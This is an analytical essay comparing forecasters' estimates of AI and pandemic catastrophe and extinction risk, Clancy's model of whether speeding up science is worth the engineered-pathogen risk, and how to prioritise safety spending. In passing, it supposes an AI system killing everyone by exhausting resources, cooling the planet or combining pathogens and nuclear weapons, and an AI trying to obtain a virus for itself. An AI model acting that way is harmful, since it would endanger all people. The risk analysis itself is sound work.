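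The superforecasters' medians imply about an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe would leave no survivors, compared with 0.7% for a pandemic. Their ratio of AI risk to pandemic risk therefore grows about 27-fold, from 1.2 for catastrophe to 32 for extinction. The experts' medians imply about 25% for AI and 26% for pandemics, so their ratio hardly changes.

An obvious reason for the superforecasters' view is that a virus stops spreading when it runs out of people to infect, and it can't look for the ones it missed. Some XPT participants thought an AI system would also leave survivors, because millions of people live in remote places and killing them would take a lot of effort for little gain. Others replied that AI could kill everyone without hunting anyone down, for example by using up resources people need or cooling the planet. It could also combine pathogens and nuclear weapons. The biorisk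 experts left no written reasons to compare with these.

The superforecasters' ratio of 32 also depends heavily on which figures are used. Their June pathogen figures were about ten times higher than their final ones, and comparing their final AI figure with those gives a ratio of only about 3, the same as the experts'. If the AI figure includes only people who answered the closing survey, the superforecasters' ratio falls to 19 and the experts' to 2. So the superforecasters probably did think AI was more likely than pathogens to cause extinction, but we can't tell from the data whether they thought it was three times as likely or thirty times as likely.

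The experts' ratio of 3 has a different weakness. Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics have the same ratio, but the two may agree partly because some of the experts had started from his book.

The counting rule could change the superforecasters' ranking for catastrophe, because their two figures are only 0.33 percentage points apart. If their AI figure includes more than 0.33 points of AI-assisted pandemics, counting those only as pandemics would put pandemics ahead. That is possible, since they gave all engineered pathogens 0.8%. The experts' ranking would stay the same under any counting rule, because subtracting even the whole 3% they gave engineered pathogens from their AI figure would leave 9% for AI against 3.85% for pandemics.

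### Why adding medians is only approximate

The 1.8% for pathogens is a sum of two medians, and the median forecaster's total could be quite different. Suppose three people forecast natural and engineered pandemics. In both cases below, the medians are 1% and 0.8%.

| | Natural, engineered and total: case A | Natural, engineered and total: case B |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1% + 3% = 4% | 1% + 0.1% = 1.1% |
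| Bob | 3% + 0.8% = 3.8% | 0.1% + 0.8% = 0.9% |
| Charlie | 0.1% + 0.1% = 0.2% | 3% + 3% = 6% |
| Median total | 3.8% | 1.1% |

The sum is exactly right if everyone's rank is the same on both questions, so that the same person is in the middle on each. The XPT was probably fairly close to this, since people who gave high figures for one risk tended to give high figures for the others. The superforecasters' median estimates of catastrophe from pathogens, AI, nuclear war (4%) and natural disasters (0.05%) also add up to 8%, close to their median of 9.05% for catastrophe from any cause. Still, if the 1.8% were a fifth too low, AI's lead among superforecasters would disappear, so it is safest to treat their two catastrophe figures as equal.

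### AI's share of the total risk

LEAP's ninth wave allows another comparison, because the same people forecast both an AI catastrophe and a catastrophe from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute divided each respondent's AI figure by their figure for any cause, then took the median of the results, which avoids the problem with adding medians. The median expert attributes 67% of the century's catastrophic risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

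In the rapid scenario, the median risk is 10% for AI and 15% for any cause, which leaves about 5 percentage points for other causes. In the slow scenario, AI's risk is 2% and its share of the total is 30%, which implies a total of nearly 7% and again leaves about 5 points for other causes. The experts seem to think faster AI progress adds to the total without changing the other risks much.

With rapid progress, the estimate for AI is twice those 5 points, but the 5 points cover nuclear war and every other cause of mass death as well as pandemics. In the XPT, pathogens made up less than a third of the superforecasters' non-AI total, and nuclear war more than two thirds. If the same were true of LEAP's experts, AI would be about six times as likely as a pandemic to cause a catastrophe, though that proportion comes from different people four years earlier.

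Some of the pandemic risk may also have been counted as AI risk. Respondents who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share treated the other causes as separate risks. These respondents may have disagreed partly about classification. Suppose two people both expect an 8% risk from AI acting alone, 3% from wars and pandemics that AI makes possible, and 4% from everything else. One could attribute 53% of the total risk to AI by counting only AI acting alone, while the other could attribute 73% by including the wars and pandemics it makes possible. To get a pandemic figure from LEAP, the institute would have to ask for one and specify where to count AI-assisted outbreaks.

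### When the disagreement changes a decision

Putting the estimates on equal terms doesn't settle whose to believe, but for some decisions the best choice is the same whichever group is right. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, tests this for one decision, whether to speed up science. Faster science makes people richer and healthier sooner, but it may also bring forward the date when small groups can engineer viruses much worse than natural ones. Clancy leaves out the risk from AI itself, because companies drive most AI progress and the policies in question would mainly affect academic research.

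The model compares a world in which science continues with one in which it stops for a year. Clancy introduces it with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. Another year of science exposes the child to one more year of danger, with a probability d of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The benefit goes to the grandchild, whose life is better by a fraction x because of higher income and by a fraction y because of better health. Science is worth continuing if

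2d < x + y.

Clancy estimates that a year of science eventually raises incomes by 0.25%, which makes x about 0.125%. He puts y at about 0.26%. With these values, the break-even value of d is about 0.2% a year. A fuller model, with a more realistic forecast of population and health, gives 0.13%.

To check whether the XPT's forecasts fall above or below that threshold, Clancy calculated how much extra danger they imply once such viruses become possible, in about 2038.

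| Extra risk per year from engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a given person | 0.0021% | 0.0385% | about 20 |
| Human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.0229% | about 140 |

Clancy compares the extra deaths that superforecasters expect to another Covid pandemic on the scale of 2021 every 48 years, and those that experts expect to one every two and a half years. If extinction is left out, this twentyfold disagreement doesn't change whether science is worth funding, because both estimates are far below the level at which science would do more harm than good. Even the experts' estimate would have to be more than three times higher to reach it. A dollar spent on science does 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year if the superforecasters are right, and 48 times as much if the experts are.

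Extinction changes this because it also destroys everything that would have come later. In the fuller model, the net benefit of a year of science works out at about 0.03 years of the whole world's present welfare, or 11 days. On the superforecasters' figures, the price is an extra 1.6-in-a-million chance of losing the future. The two balance if the future is worth

0.03 / 0.0000016 ≈ 19,000 years of present welfare.

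With the experts' figures, the benefit is smaller, the risk is much larger, and the break-even value is only 95 years. The answer then depends on how much the future is worth.

| Way of valuing the future | Years of present welfare | Superforecasters right | Experts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount it by 1.1% a year | about 130 | speed up | don't |
| Discount it by 0.2% a year | about 1,750 | speed up | don't |
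| Count 10,000 years equally, with people ten times as rich | about 21,500 | don't | don't |

A discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit's value falls with each year of delay. US government guidance from 2023, withdrawn in 2025, recommended 1.1% for the very long run, and an earlier study of research spending used 0.2%. The first two rows also assume that incomes grow by 1% a year. The two groups' forecasts lead to different choices only if the future is worth between 95 and 19,000 years of present welfare. Someone who sees even a one-in-a-trillion chance that humanity will settle the galaxy could value the future at more than a million years of present welfare, and would then reject faster science on either forecast.

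The boundaries are also uncertain. In a simpler version of the model, where the health benefits of science never taper off, the boundaries rise to about 470 and 91,000 years. At a 1.1% discount rate, science would then be worth speeding up even on the experts' figures.

Clancy gives the superforecasters about a three-in-four chance of being right, partly because people who worried more about AI also worried more about unrelated dangers. The third of XPT participants most concerned about AI gave natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes a 0.14% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. The least concerned third gave them 0.01%. Clancy infers that one side has a general bias, and thinks it more likely that pessimists choose to study catastrophes than that optimists win forecasting contests. But forecasters lose little in contests by understating the chance of rare upheavals, so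 the superforecasters could be the biased side.

Clancy also cites a 2014 report in which specialists estimated how many biological attacks various groups would carry out from 2013 to 2022. Their low estimates total 1.2 attacks and their middle estimates total 2.75. There was apparently one attack, an outcome only about twice as likely under the low estimates as under the middle ones. After Clancy wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the XPT's two groups were about equally accurate on questions that had resolved, which makes three in four look somewhat high.

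Even if the experts are right about the danger, faster science might not increase it. Clancy sees a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, and a 50% chance that faster science would reduce the risk by bringing defences sooner. The probability that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk is therefore 25% × 50% × 50%, or about 6%. Clancy distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience, and so declines to multiply this probability by the value of the future.

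Doing the multiplication anyway shows how much the result depends on the three-in-four figure. If faster science has no effect on extinction in the cases where Clancy expects it to be harmless or helpful, the break-even value of the future is about 1,900 years. If the two groups are equally likely to be right, it is about 900 years. Someone who discounts the future by 0.2% a year, and so values it at 1,750 years, would speed up science in the first case but not in the second.

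### From probability to priority

Showing that AI is the more likely catastrophe would not settle where to spend the next dollar. The XPT's participants evidently treated these as separate questions. The superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but when they divided an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, they gave AI the largest share. They put nuclear war first only in the closing survey, when they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was spending anything on these risks. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded at the time.

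Existing spending can matter more than probability in deciding where the next dollar should go. Suppose, as a simple model, that each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same fraction of it. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to the risk divided by current spending. The experts' figures are 12% for AI and 3.85% for pandemics. If the world spent $10 billion a year on preventing AI catastrophe and $1 billion on preventing pandemics of that size, the next dollar would do about three times as much good if spent on pandemics. If nobody had spent anything yet, the best split under the same model would be about three to one in favor of AI.

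Risks also differ in how much a dollar can reduce them. Superforecasters put the risk of a pandemic catastrophe at 1.8% and an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. If a billion dollars of vaccine research and better ventilation removed 5% of the pandemic risk, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 0.09 percentage points. If a billion dollars of AI safety research removed 1% of the AI risk, the chance would fall by about 0.02 points. The 5% and 1% are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real figures. They are probably harder to estimate for AI, because health officials can test a vaccine against existing viruses, but researchers can't yet test a safety method on the systems they fear most.

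Comparing safety measures means counting the benefits people give up as well as the money they spend. Stockpiling masks takes little besides money, but slowing AI would also delay whatever good it might do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panelists expected rapid progress to bring more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate, and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. So even if a pause and a stockpile cost the same to run, the pause has to prevent more harm to be equally worthwhile.

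A government can often pursue both scientific progress and safety. Clancy recommends treating faster science and lower biological risk as separate goals with separate policies, much as a government can cut taxes to encourage growth while subsidising clean energy. Research that makes pathogens more dangerous is an exception, because it puts the two goals in direct conflict.

Some measures reduce both risks, and officials who budget for each hazard separately can undervalue them. In the earlier example, the risk was 2% from pandemics without AI, 1% from AI-assisted pandemics and 2.5% from AI in other ways. Stronger safeguards on AI models might halve the risk from AI-assisted pandemics and remove a tenth of the other AI risk, for a total reduction of 0.75 percentage points. An AI agency that counts AI-assisted outbreaks as pandemics would credit the safeguards with only 0.25 points and might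 decide they cost too much. A health ministry might ignore them because they involve software. Officials could also undervalue the screening of DNA orders if they treat it only as a pandemic measure, since it would also hinder an AI system that tried to obtain a virus for itself. Officials should value such measures by adding up all the deaths they would prevent, whatever the cause, and counting each death once.
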